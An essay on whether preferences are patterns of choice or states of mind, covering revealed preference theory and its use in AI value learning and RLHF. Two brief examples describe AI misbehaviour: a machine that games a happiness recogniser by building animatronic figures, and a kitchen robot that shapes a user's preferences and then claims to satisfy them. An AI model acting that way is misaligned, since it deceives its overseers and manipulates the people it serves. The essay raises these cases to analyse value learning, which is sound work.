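# Mentalist and Behaviourist Accounts of Preference, and What They Mean for Value Learning

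## Preferences, choices and machines that learn values

A preference is a comparison someone makes between options, as when Ana prefers tea to coffee. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, moral philosophers argue over whether satisfying them is what makes a life go well, and engineers now train AI systems on records of them. People rarely need to ask what sort of thing a preference is, but the question becomes hard to avoid when machines learn from people.

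Suppose that on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday Ana finds a pot of tea beside a pot of coffee in the office kitchen and pours herself tea.

"Ana prefers tea" may only summarise what she does, or would do, when she can choose between tea and another drink. Philosophers of economics call this view behaviourism about preference, which is different from behavioural economics, the use of psychology in economic models. The sentence may instead name a mental state that helps cause her to choose tea, a view called mentalism. Or it may describe an answer she puts together each time she chooses, from whatever happens to strike her, with no prior ranking of drinks. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

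Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, ask whether the preferences in an economist's model merely re-describe behaviour or are real things that, like electrons, nobody observes directly. Their example is Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. The ordinary explanation is that he has a preference for coffee and believes that Starbucks has coffee and the office doesn't. A mentalist takes this preference and belief to be real states of Franz, while a behaviourist takes them to be a compact description of where he goes and what he buys.

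*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) traces the constructed view partly to experiments in which supposedly equivalent ways of asking a question drew systematically different answers. The view overlaps with mentalism more than the labels suggest. Someone who constructs an answer uses her mind to do so, and she presumably draws on lasting attitudes, such as a dislike of bitterness. But on this view, Ana had no settled preference between tea and coffee before she saw the pots.

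### Rankings, utilities and choices

Behaviourists and mentalists share one formal framework, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out. A *preference relation* ranks a set of options. The symbol ≽ means that the person considers one option at least as good as another. If tea ≽ coffee holds for Ana but coffee ≽ tea does not, she strictly prefers tea, written tea ≻ coffee. If tea ≽ coffee and coffee ≽ tea both hold, she is indifferent, written tea ∼ coffee.

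The relation has *completeness* if, for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. When the kitchen adds juice, Ana's relation stays complete only if she can rank juice against tea and against coffee, ties allowed. People often cannot do this for harder pairs, which leaves gaps in their preferences. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Ana may have a view about juice that a minute's thought would uncover, or it may be unsettled which view she would reach, in which case either ranking would be a fair way to fill the gap. People who think we construct our preferences suspect that many gaps are of this second kind.

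*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, if Ana ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as juice, she must rank tea at least as high as juice. The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. After three swaps, she has the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. Critics dispute the assumption that she would keep paying regardless of what she had already lost. An argument against transitivity uses a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth.

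An *ordinal utility function* u gives each option a number, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. Ana's numbers could be 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice, or 100, 2 and −7, because only the order matters. With finitely many options, such a function exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive. To express how much more Ana likes tea, theorists use gambles. If she is indifferent between a sure coffee and a coin toss between tea and juice, coffee's utility is halfway between those of tea and juice.

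A *choice function* C takes any menu, or set of available options, and returns the options the person would choose. For Ana, C({tea, coffee}) = {tea}. The function covers every menu, including those she has never faced, but her choices on the three mornings determine its value for only one. Recovering a ranking from a choice function requires further conditions on how choices from different menus fit together, called the axioms of revealed preference.

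### What anyone can record

An *observable* is a variable that somebody can record: the cup Ana fills, the price she will pay, the words she uses. A *latent variable* is one that people don't record directly but infer from observables, as a doctor infers an infection from a temperature and a blood count. An *elicitation method* is a way of asking for a preference. Someone could ask Ana to choose a drink, to name a price for each, to score each out of ten, or to say what price would make coffee as appealing to her as tea at two pounds. Theories of rational choice require equivalent methods to give the same ranking, a principle that Slovic calls procedure invariance. If Ana picks tea and then offers more money for coffee, either she made a mistake or her two answers did not come from a single ranking.

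A latent variable need not be a state of mind. The office manager could infer a "tea tendency" from Ana's record and use it to order supplies without assuming anything about what goes on in her head. Mentalists claim that preference is latent and also that it is something in Ana that helps cause her choices.

### Machines that learn what people value

A *value learner* is an AI system that infers what people value and acts on the result. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed value learners as an alternative to agents that maximise a reward signal, because the goals of reward maximisers would often bring them into conflict with people. A value learner starts without the utility function it is to maximise, but it can learn that function if its designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

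Researchers want machines to learn values because nobody knows how to write values down and program them in. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses an earlier proposal to build a system that recognises happiness from faces, voices and posture, and then have a machine bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. The machine would do best by manufacturing enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. Nobody can write a formal test for whether a video contains a cat either, so engineers train a recogniser on labelled examples. Soares explores the same approach for values, using labelled outcomes instead of labelled pictures.

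Dewey's proviso about evidence matters a great deal, as a toy calculation with Ana shows. Suppose a value learner starts with even odds on whether she ranks tea above coffee or coffee above tea, and its designers have assumed that people take the drink they rank higher nine times in ten. Each cup of tea then multiplies the odds in favour of tea by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so by Wednesday they are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. But this result depends on the nine-in-ten rule, which the designers assumed and Ana's behaviour did not establish. If the coffee pot had been empty all three days, she would have taken tea on either hypothesis, and the odds should not have moved. And if she forms her answer afresh each day under the same conditions (the same cold kitchen, the tea always nearer the door), three cups may provide little more evidence than one.

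A machine can learn about preferences from much more than choices between cups of tea. Ana can say which of two options is better, rate an option, or state plainly what she wants. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, also covers demonstrations, in which a person does the task herself, and corrections to what a machine has done. Like earlier surveys, it distinguishes explicit feedback, which people give on purpose, from implicit feedback, such as a facial expression.

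Brain signals are a form of implicit feedback. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can across a cluttered table, using the brain's electrical response to noticing an error. A classifier estimated the probability p that a segment of scalp recording contained this response, and the arm received 1 − p as a reward, along with signals for success and collision. Arms trained this way did about as well as arms trained on a detailed hand-written reward, even though the classifier was only slightly better than chance for some people. But the recordings came from twelve people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that noisy error signals can guide learning, but weaker evidence that the arm learned which route anyone wanted it to take.

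Researchers often put these varied signals into one format. The formal model in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback and treats each as a choice from a set. When Ana corrects a robot's path to the kettle, the model treats her as having chosen that correction from all those she could have made. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that others have extended a similar model of noisy choice to sentences. This is convenient, but it sides with the behaviourist account by treating "I prefer tea" as one more piece of behaviour, like lifting the pot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the alternative view, that the words are a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind.

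Today's language models are trained partly on comparisons, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments of which of its answers is better and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Labellers only choose the best of the answers they are shown, which may all be wrong. AI systems now supply some of the judgments too, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest models.

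### What the data are evidence of

Engineers can do all this without deciding what a preference is, and mostly they have. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Sotala (2016) made much the same complaint about value-learning proposals in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*.

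The omission matters when we ask what a learner could get wrong. Suppose Ana now works as a labeller and picks the longer of two answers to a medical question. For a behaviourist, her pick is evidence about her other picks. On this view, a reward model that predicted every choice she would make between answers would be completely right about her preferences between them, and anyone who suspected an error could, at least in principle, offer her the choice and see what she picked.

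A mentalist thinks that such a model could still be mistaken. Perhaps Ana wants accurate answers and took the longer one because she believed a false claim in it. The model would predict her picks perfectly, but a machine that acted on it would keep giving her false claims that she doesn't want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adopts the mentalist position outright and treats values as psychological facts, each of them an outcome paired with a number for how the agent would judge it. This makes errors harder to detect, because the data on picks are the same whether or not the model is right about her values. Dietrich and List would answer that verbal reports, physiology and neuroscience can also be evidence of what someone prefers.

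If Ana constructed her verdict, it is evidence about her and the question together. If she were asked for a score out of ten, or shown the shorter answer first, she might construct a different verdict without having made a mistake either time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on work about political opinion, in which people hold a range of considerations and answer from whichever are salient when someone asks. A learner would then be wrong to treat an answer to one question as if it held for all of them. More data of the same kind will not fix this, because averaging over many labellers removes random errors but not a bias that they share, such as one caused by the page layout. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) accordingly describes the resulting errors as structured, whereas labels are usually thought of as noisy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the further concern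 that if people form preferences while dealing with a system, the system helps to produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy. For example, a kitchen robot that always offers Ana tea first may lead her to prefer tea, and then count serving it as satisfying her preference.

A value learner might aim to learn either a pattern in someone's choices or a state of mind. The pattern is closer to the data, but it may not be what anyone hoped a machine would serve. The state of mind sounds closer to that hope, but it has to be inferred, and if Ana builds her answers on the spot, there may be no settled preference to infer.

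The other question comes from research on how different minds can share concepts. A *natural latent* is a hidden variable that, under certain conditions on the observables, any two minds modelling those observables must share. If Ana's preference for tea were a natural latent, a machine that had watched her for a month and a colleague who had known her for years could be sure they meant the same thing by it. The claim that only a preference in the mentalist's sense could be a natural latent needs testing.

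## Preference defined by choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of preferences. His colleagues explained what people buy by supposing that each shopper ranks baskets of goods and buys the highest-ranked one she can afford. Nobody could observe such a ranking, and most economists doubted that anyone could measure utility. Samuelson wanted to start from rules about purchases and derive from them everything the rankings implied about demand, "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis". According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), his programme ended up producing tools for working out people's utility functions.

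### From Samuelson to Afriat

When a shopper buys basket x but could have afforded basket y, economists say she reveals a preference for x over y. If p is the list of prices that day and p·x is the cost of x at those prices, she reveals this preference whenever p·x ≥ p·y. The revealed preference is strict if p·x > p·y, because she could have bought y and spent the change on more of something.

Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that a shopper who buys x when she could afford a different basket y never buys y when she could afford x. Suppose tea costs £1 a box and coffee £2 a bag, and Ana buys the basket (1, 2), meaning one box of tea and two bags of coffee. She spends £5, and the basket (2, 1) would have cost £4. The next week tea costs £2 and coffee £1, and she buys (2, 1). She again spends £5, and (1, 2) would have cost £4. She has strictly revealed a preference for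 each basket over the other, so the axiom fails. If she had instead bought (2, 1) the first week and (1, 2) the second, she would have spent £4 each time, and the other basket would have cost £5. Neither purchase would then reveal a preference over the other basket, so the axiom would hold.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss an inconsistency. Suppose Ana has £2 a day for one drink. On Monday tea costs £2, coffee £1 and juice £3, and she buys tea. On Tuesday tea costs £3, coffee £2 and juice £1, and she buys coffee. On Wednesday tea costs £1, coffee £3 and juice £2, and she buys juice. No two days conflict, because she can afford each pair of drinks on only one day. But she has chosen tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, and no ranking allows that. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the *strong axiom*, which rules out such loops of any length,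 and showed that it captures everything the rankings imply about demand.

Samuelson's axiom did not capture one implication of utility theory. If a shopper is compensated for small price changes, a penny rise in the price of tea changes her coffee purchases by as much as a penny rise in the price of coffee changes her tea purchases. In 1938 Samuelson wrote that he could not see why this mattered much. Beck notes that after Houthakker derived it, Samuelson said he had always wanted a theory with all the empirical implications of utility theory. By then he was trying to match utility theory on what he took to be firmer foundations.

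Ana also breaks both axioms if prices stay the same for two weeks and she buys a different basket each week at the same total cost, though she may simply be indifferent between the two. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, allows this and forbids only loops that contain at least one strict preference. Let xᵢ be the basket she buys in week i and pᵢ that week's prices. GARP requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ, which means that she did not buy xⱼ when she could have had xᵢ for less.

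In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem of the subject. In the form given by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a record of purchases could have come from someone maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP. That in turn holds exactly when there is a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each week such that, for every pair of weeks i and j,

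Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here Uᵢ is the utility of the basket she bought in week i, λᵢ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to her that week, and pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) is how much more the other basket would have cost. If the other basket would have cost less, its utility must have been lower.

In Ana's original purchases, each basket would have cost £1 less than the one she bought, so we need U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Each basket would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible. For the swapped purchases we need U₂ ≤ U₁ + λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + λ₂, and it's enough to set both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1. Afriat's method then builds a utility function by taking the smallest of the right-hand sides. For t boxes of tea and c bags of coffee, this gives

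u(t, c) = min(t + 2c − 4, 2t + c − 4).

Both of Ana's baskets score 0, and nothing else that she could have bought for £4 in either week scores higher.

We could also set U₁ to 0 and U₂ to 0.5, or the other way round, so these purchases fit a preference for either basket. If a record passes the test, at least one ranking would account for it, and usually many would.

Real shoppers often violate GARP, and in 1972 Afriat proposed an *efficiency index* to measure how badly. We count Ana as revealing a preference for x over y only if y would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent on x, and the index is the highest e at which her record satisfies GARP. She spent £5 and the other basket would have cost £4, so her index is 0.8, as if she were maximising utility but wasting up to a fifth of her money. Because the index is a single number for the whole record, it gives little indication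 of which purchases caused the violations. An alternative is to find the largest set of purchases that satisfies GARP, but this discards a purchase that breaks the axiom by a penny as readily as one that breaks it by pounds.

### Choices made and choices someone would make

Suppose nobody has ever offered Ana cocoa and lemonade together. If "Ana prefers cocoa" means that she has picked cocoa when she could have had either, then she doesn't prefer it, since she has never had that choice. If it means that she has never picked lemonade when she could have had cocoa, then she does prefer cocoa, but by the same reasoning she also prefers lemonade. Neither result makes sense, so people who define preference by choice usually define it by what someone *would* choose.

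Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, defines preference in terms of choice. In his technical sense, Eve weakly prefers x to y if there is at least one circumstance in which she would choose to get x for certain when she could have had y for certain instead. Suppose the possible dishes are lobster, steak and salad. If Eve would take lobster whenever it is on the menu, and steak whenever there is steak but no lobster, then she strictly prefers lobster to steak and steak to salad. Clarke thinks that when economists say Eve prefers lobster, they are using shorthand for this pattern of choices.

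This gives up much of what attracted Samuelson to choices, because nobody can observe what Ana would pick from menus she has never faced. Economists estimate it by fitting a utility function to the choices they have seen and using it to predict the rest. The behaviourist's preference is therefore a latent variable too, like the office manager's "tea tendency".

The definition also needs a limit on which circumstances count, since Eve would choose salad if she became a vegetarian. Clarke excludes far-fetched circumstances, meaning those in which her commonsense preferences would differ from her actual ones. He accepts that his definition can't reduce preference to something else, because we already need some idea of Eve's commonsense preferences to know which hypothetical choices count.

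### Two theses with one name

Dietrich and List distinguish two claims that people call revealed preference theory. The *epistemological* thesis is that economists may use only choices as evidence. The *ontological* thesis is that preference, as economists use the word, consists only of choices and patterns of choice.

A mentalist can accept the epistemological thesis and hold that economists can infer Ana's state of mind only from her choices. Dietrich and List point out that the word "revealed" suggests this view, because it implies that choices are evidence of something else.

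Clarke does the opposite, accepting something close to the ontological thesis while rejecting the epistemological one. He imagines researchers at Coke who spend a year offering twenty people combinations of Coke and Pepsi. They find that each person picks the combination of x cans of Coke and y cans of Pepsi with the highest value of a ln(x) + (1 − a) ln(y), where a is a number that differs from person to person. For Conor a is 2/3, so he would take four Cokes and one Pepsi over two of each (0.92 against 0.69). For Rose a is 1/4, so she would take two of each (0.69 against 0.35). Then the researchers discover that the skin's electrical response while someone drinks a Coke is an excellent predictor of a. They can now test a thousand people cheaply and improve their estimate for the whole country. Their model is only about what people would choose, but much of the evidence for it now comes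 from skin measurements.

The ontological thesis is also narrow. Beck describes it as behaviourism about a technical term, so it commits an economist only to a particular use of "preference" in her work. She can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean this as a report on her state of mind.

### Mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) is the most uncompromising recent statement of the behaviourist view. Its main target is neuroeconomics, which uses brain measurements to study economic decisions. Dietrich and List find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's position, about evidence, content and method.

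Gul and Pesendorfer's "The Case for Mindless Economics" argues that economists should test their theories only against what people choose. This permits more psychology than the title suggests. In a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion (2015), they describe it as common practice for economists to take inspiration from psychology and to heed experiments that challenge a model's assumptions about behaviour. They object to using brain data to reject an economic model directly. If a scan showed Ana's brain responding more strongly to coffee than to tea, that would not count against a model in which she prefers tea, but seeing her choose coffee over tea would.

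Gul and Pesendorfer claim that an economic theory has no content beyond its implications for choice, so two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. Amartya Sen's dinner guest, who passes over the largest apple, might be polite or might only want to seem polite. If both explanations predicted the same choice from every menu, Gul and Pesendorfer would see no difference between them for an economist to investigate.

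The claim about content doesn't establish the claim about evidence, though it's natural to use the first to support the second. Even if an economic theory is only about choices, anything that reliably predicts choices is evidence for or against it, and that can include facts about brains. Clarke's example of the Coke researchers illustrates this. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), gives a weaker objection. He accepts that a theory's subject can make some facts irrelevant to it, since no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but he thinks Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate from psychology by definition.

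*How mindless is standard economics really?* raises a further difficulty for the claim about evidence. It argues that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, and that economists already make meaningful use of other evidence. If so, Gul and Pesendorfer are asking economists to abandon part of the standard theory that Gul and Pesendorfer themselves want to protect.

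The claim about method is that a theory should represent what people choose, ideally as the maximisation of something. Dietrich and List reply that whether people maximise anything is an empirical matter. Herbert Simon, for example, proposed that people often *satisfice*, taking an option that is good enough without looking for the best. Afriat's theorem supports their reply, because it shows that choices can contradict the hypothesis of maximisation. Ana's first pair of purchases doesn't fit any increasing utility function over baskets of tea and coffee, and an economist who insisted on one would have to make it depend on something else as well, such as the week or her mood.

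### Choice, preference and belief

The philosopher Daniel Hausman and others object that choices reveal preferences only when we know what the chooser believes. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict his future behaviour badly. Beck argues that if preferences were nothing but choices, we could know Sam's preferences without knowing about his mistake.

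The problem is easy to miss in Samuelson's setting, because models of consumer choice usually assume that shoppers know everything relevant about what they can buy. Without that assumption, we can't be sure that even Ana's choices were inconsistent. Suppose that in the second week she misread the labels and thought the first week's prices still applied. She believed that her basket (2, 1) cost £4 and that she couldn't afford (1, 2) at £5. Given those beliefs, her choices were consistent, and they violate the axiom only because we used the real prices.

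The difficulty is sharper with gambles. In Clarke's *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), Eve assigns a utility of 100 to hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 to hearing a Beyoncé song, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. Gamble I gives her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. Gamble II gives her the songs the other way round and is worth 85, so she takes gamble I. Another Eve might assign 100 to Beyoncé and 80 to Aerosmith, and think the chance of a diamond is 75 per cent. Her expected utilities are the same, so she takes gamble I too. In general, gamble I beats gamble II by (1 − 2p)(a − b), where p is the probability she gives to a diamond and a and b are the utilities of Aerosmith and Beyoncé. Reversing both her tastes and her beliefs changes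 the sign of both factors, so their product and her choice stay the same.

A behaviourist can tell the two Eves apart by offering each a direct choice between the songs. The first will choose Aerosmith and the second Beyoncé, and once we know their tastes, we can use their gambles to infer what they believe about the deck. But this works only if each Eve believes she will hear the song she picks. Sam was certain to get wasabi, yet his choice didn't show that he liked it, because he didn't know what he was choosing. It is usually safe to assume that people in a supermarket know what they are choosing, but this is an assumption about their minds, and anyone who programs a machine to infer a reward function from behaviour needs a similar one.

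The simplest reply is to include the belief in the definition, so that "Sam prefers avocado to wasabi" means that he would choose avocado if he knew which was which. Beck reports that the philosopher Francesco Guala considered this reply for the behaviourists and rejected it, because it brings back the psychological concepts they meant to eliminate. Guala himself thinks that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can be produced by different mechanisms, so they are neither plain regularities in behaviour nor mental states.

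Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the objection. She grants that economists have to consider what people believe, but only to describe the options. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for these descriptions. A description should fit what the chooser believes about her options and their consequences, and it should include any feature she perceives that would affect her choice. On this account, Sam chose a spoonful of what he took to be avocado cream. If Ana thinks the coffee pot is empty, she has chosen tea over juice and revealed nothing about her preference for coffee. Preferences are still patterns in what people choose, once the options are described as the choosers see them.

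Beck replies that this only relabels the problem. Ana's beliefs about whether the tea is hot matter to her choice and her beliefs about the colour of the pot don't, and the obvious explanation is that she cares about the temperature and not the pot. Thoma's conditions would then pick out exactly the features that Ana's preferences track. But Thoma could find out which features matter by varying them and seeing what people choose, even without an explanation, so her account of preference seems to survive. The epistemological thesis is harder to defend, because someone has to find out what Ana thinks is in the pot, and we can't infer that from her taking tea unless we already know which drink she prefers. Thoma regards her limited mentalism as compatible with standard methods, and in a sense it is, because economists have always assumed that shoppers know which products are available.

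Thoma has also argued, in work that Beck discusses, that mentalists can't account for the preferences in economists' models. She describes someone who drinks coffee one day for its taste and tea the next to stay calm for a meeting. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank options as specific as "coffee on a day with no important meeting". Few people have such rankings in mind. On the day without a meeting, this person simply likes the taste of coffee, and she would have thought about her nerves only if she had a meeting.

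Beck answers Thoma that the coffee drinker's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if she is unaware of most of it. Mentalists don't have to think that preferences are conscious judgments. This seems a fair reply, though Thoma's example should also interest people who think we construct our preferences, since the coffee drinker decides afresh each morning from whatever is on her mind.

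### Can a pattern explain a choice?

We normally say that Ana took tea because she prefers it, but this explains nothing if her preference is just the fact that she takes tea. The game theorist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference, accepts this and calls the ordinary way of speaking the Causal Utility Fallacy. On his view, Ana's choice is our reason for saying she prefers tea, and her preference does not explain her choice.

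Other defenders want to keep the explanations. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that the objection relies on the wrong theory of explanation. Vredenburgh thinks revealed preference theorists should adopt a *unificationist* theory, on which we explain things by showing that many of them fit a few patterns. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, goes further, arguing that dispositions to choose can be causes.

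Vredenburgh's main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents from two groups live on a grid. Each agent stays put if the share of its neighbours from its own group is at least a threshold F, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell that meets the threshold. When the groups are about the same size, the agents end up scattered at random if F is below a third and segregated if it is above. The threshold is a rule of behaviour, with no assumptions about why agents follow it. Changing it changes the pattern, so it counts as a cause on theories that define causes by what would happen if things were different. Vredenburgh thinks the threshold can explain segregation better than the residents' states of mind can, because the outcome is the same even though some residents may be hostile to the other group while others merely like having a few neighbours of their own kind.

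The agents still need beliefs about who their neighbours are. Vredenburgh replies to Hausman that we should not assume, before looking at the science, that only mental states can combine with beliefs to produce a choice. This is reasonable, but she allows that her opponents may be right about a single person's choice, which we can often explain better by asking for that person's reasons. Her argument is about patterns across many people, so it does little to help us learn what Ana prefers.

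Beck argues against the causal claim for individuals. Suppose Ana picks tea over coffee, and would also rather have a coin toss that might win her tea than one that might win her coffee. If preferences are choices, the way to change her preference is to change her choice of drink and nothing else. Now suppose someone jogs her arm so that she picks up the coffee. She would surely still want the coin toss for tea, because whatever led to both choices is unaffected. A behaviourist could reply that picking up the coffee by accident isn't a choice, but then choosing involves intending to do something, and intentions are mental states.

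Clarke takes no position on these questions about belief and explicitly declines to address Hausman's objection. He also doesn't deny that people have preferences in the ordinary sense. He points out that a map may use a blue line to show that a motorway joins London and Bristol, and nobody concludes that motorways are blue lines. His case for the shorthand rests on the example of a shopper called Adam. An economist's model gives Adam one stable ranking of everything he buys. Adam's real preferences vary with his mood, and he compulsively buys kitchenware that he has no use for and doesn't enjoy, although he would much rather rent films. The model might still predict his monthly spending well, because it exaggerates how much he likes kitchenware, and this makes up for leaving out the compulsion. Clarke concludes that an economist should accept the model as a description of how prices and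 taxes affect what Adam buys, but reject it as a description of his mind.

For economists with that aim, this is a good defence of defining preference by choice. Clarke's later paper stresses that the whole dispute depends on the aim in the same way. An AI system that used the same model as a guide to what Adam values would buy him more saucepans, and further records of his shopping would only make the system more confident in doing so.

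## Preference as a mental state that explains choice

Most people would say that Adam prefers renting films to buying saucepans, even if his purchases suggest otherwise. Mentalists can agree, because they take his preference to be a state of mind, and a compulsion can stop him from acting on it. Nothing stops Ana from acting on her preference for tea. It helps cause her to reach for the teapot, and she would still have it if both pots were empty. But mentalists disagree about which state of mind a preference is, and not all of their accounts imply that Adam prefers renting films.

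### Which state of mind

Hausman holds that preferences in economics are *total subjective comparative evaluations*. Ana prefers tea to coffee if she judges tea to be better, taking into account everything she considers relevant. Her evaluation is comparative because it ranks tea against something else, whereas she could want tea without ranking it. It is subjective because it concerns the drinks as she understands them, so she can prefer a pot of tea that, unknown to her, went cold an hour ago. It is total because it covers taste, price, manners and anything else that bears on her choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. Economists can predict choices from preferences, beliefs and constraints only if preferences are total in this sense. If Ana's preference covered only taste, they would not predict that she leaves the last of the tea for a colleague.

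Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economists don't use Hausman's conception and would be wrong to, and that they need no explicit definition of this kind. Angner took Hausman to mean that people arrive at their preferences by weighing up every consideration. Hausman has replied that "total" means the opposite of "partial", not of "careless", so a total evaluation may rest on a whim. This makes his account easier to believe, but it doesn't resolve Adam's case. If everything except beliefs and constraints affects Adam's choices through his preferences, his compulsion gives him a preference for saucepans. To avoid this, Hausman would have to count the compulsion as a constraint, or say that Adam's choices don't follow his preferences and that the economists' model of choice doesn't fit him.

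Dietrich and List start from the roles that mental states play. A belief represents the world, and a preference motivates action. *Functionalists* in the philosophy of mind think that playing such a role is all it takes to be a mental state of that kind. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing the role is a good sign of a mental state, which may also have other features, such as how it feels. On this view, Ana can prefer the tea without judging anything, as long as something in her steers her towards it. But something also steers Adam towards the kitchenware, and if motivating action is the mark of a preference, it's hard to see why that doesn't count as one.

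The third account, in Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), treats a preference as a disposition to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs, rather than as behaviour or a mental state. Different mechanisms can underlie the same disposition. Guala compares preferences to the solubility of salt, which we can rely on without knowing anything about ions. In his example, Tony fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time his stomach turned, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and the third time he refused out of habit, without thinking about it. In all three cases, it is correct to say that Tony has a preference against pepperoni pizza.

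The mechanisms in Tony's case are all psychological. Guala thinks some other mechanisms are not, and illustrates this with two cases that have the same structure. In the first, a shopper is comparing cars X, Y and Z. From best to worst, the cars rank X, Y, Z on comfort; Z, X, Y on speed; and Y, Z, X on price. To save effort, she picks whichever car wins on two of the three features, so she takes X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In the second, three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates Smith, Jones and Brown. The first member's order is Smith, Jones, Brown; the second's is Brown, Smith, Jones; and the third's is Jones, Brown, Smith. Majority votes on each pair put Smith above Jones, Jones above Brown and Brown above Smith.

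The shopper and the committee both have circular preferences, but the shopper's come from a mental shortcut, while the committee's come from its voting rule, even though no member has circular preferences. Fixing the committee would mean changing its rules. Economists also ascribe preferences to households, and biologists ascribe them to hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to abandon a good shell than a poor one when given an electric shock. Guala therefore thinks "preference" is like "force" in physics, an abstract term that scientists have to specify differently for different cases. Hausman has accepted this criticism and now limits his account to human preferences.

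This matters less for people, because Guala agrees that the mechanisms behind human choices are mainly psychological. His disagreement with mentalists is largely about whether the word "preference" should also apply to other decision-makers, such as committees and crabs.

### An argument from scientific practice

Dietrich and List argue that even economists who only want to predict choices should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. Their argument doesn't assume any interest in psychology. Our best theories of economic choice are committed to relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. In a normal science, researchers provisionally treat what their best theories are committed to as real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Economics is a normal science, so economists should treat preferences and beliefs this way.

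The first premise relies on the notion of *ontological commitment*. A theory is committed to whatever appears in every model of it that its users regard as admissible, so the theory couldn't be true without those things. The standard theory of particle physics was committed to the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one. Similarly, every model of a standard theory of choice contains a preference relation or a utility function. The theory is committed only to what the admissible models share, not to every detail of each one. If utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and juice account for Ana's choices between gambles, then 30, 20 and 10 do so equally well. All the admissible models put coffee halfway between the other two, so the theory is committed to that but not to the particular numbers.

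Economists could try to avoid treating preferences as mental states by restating their theory. Houthakker and Afriat showed that one can state the theory of demand either as utility maximisation or as a set of rules about purchases, without mentioning utility. But this works best for shoppers who know exactly what they are buying. In theories of gambles and games, beliefs and preferences play separate roles, and it's much harder to remove either.

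Idealisation is a more serious problem for this premise. Standard theories posit complete and transitive rankings, but nobody has such a ranking of everything she might choose. An opponent could say that these rankings, like frictionless planes, don't exist. Dietrich and List reply that a physicist's model of a planet or a volcano also leaves out most of the details, yet nobody concludes that planets don't exist. A theory only has to preserve some of the structure of what it represents.

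That is a good reply if there is something to simplify. Astronomers can see the planet and know what their model omits, but whether Ana has a ranking in her head is what's in dispute. The car shopper has three rankings of features and a rule for combining them, but no overall ranking of the cars for a model to approximate, so it would be a mistake to treat a ranking of X, Y and Z as a simplified picture of her mind. The reply is more plausible for someone who has narrowed her search to a few cars and thought carefully about each.

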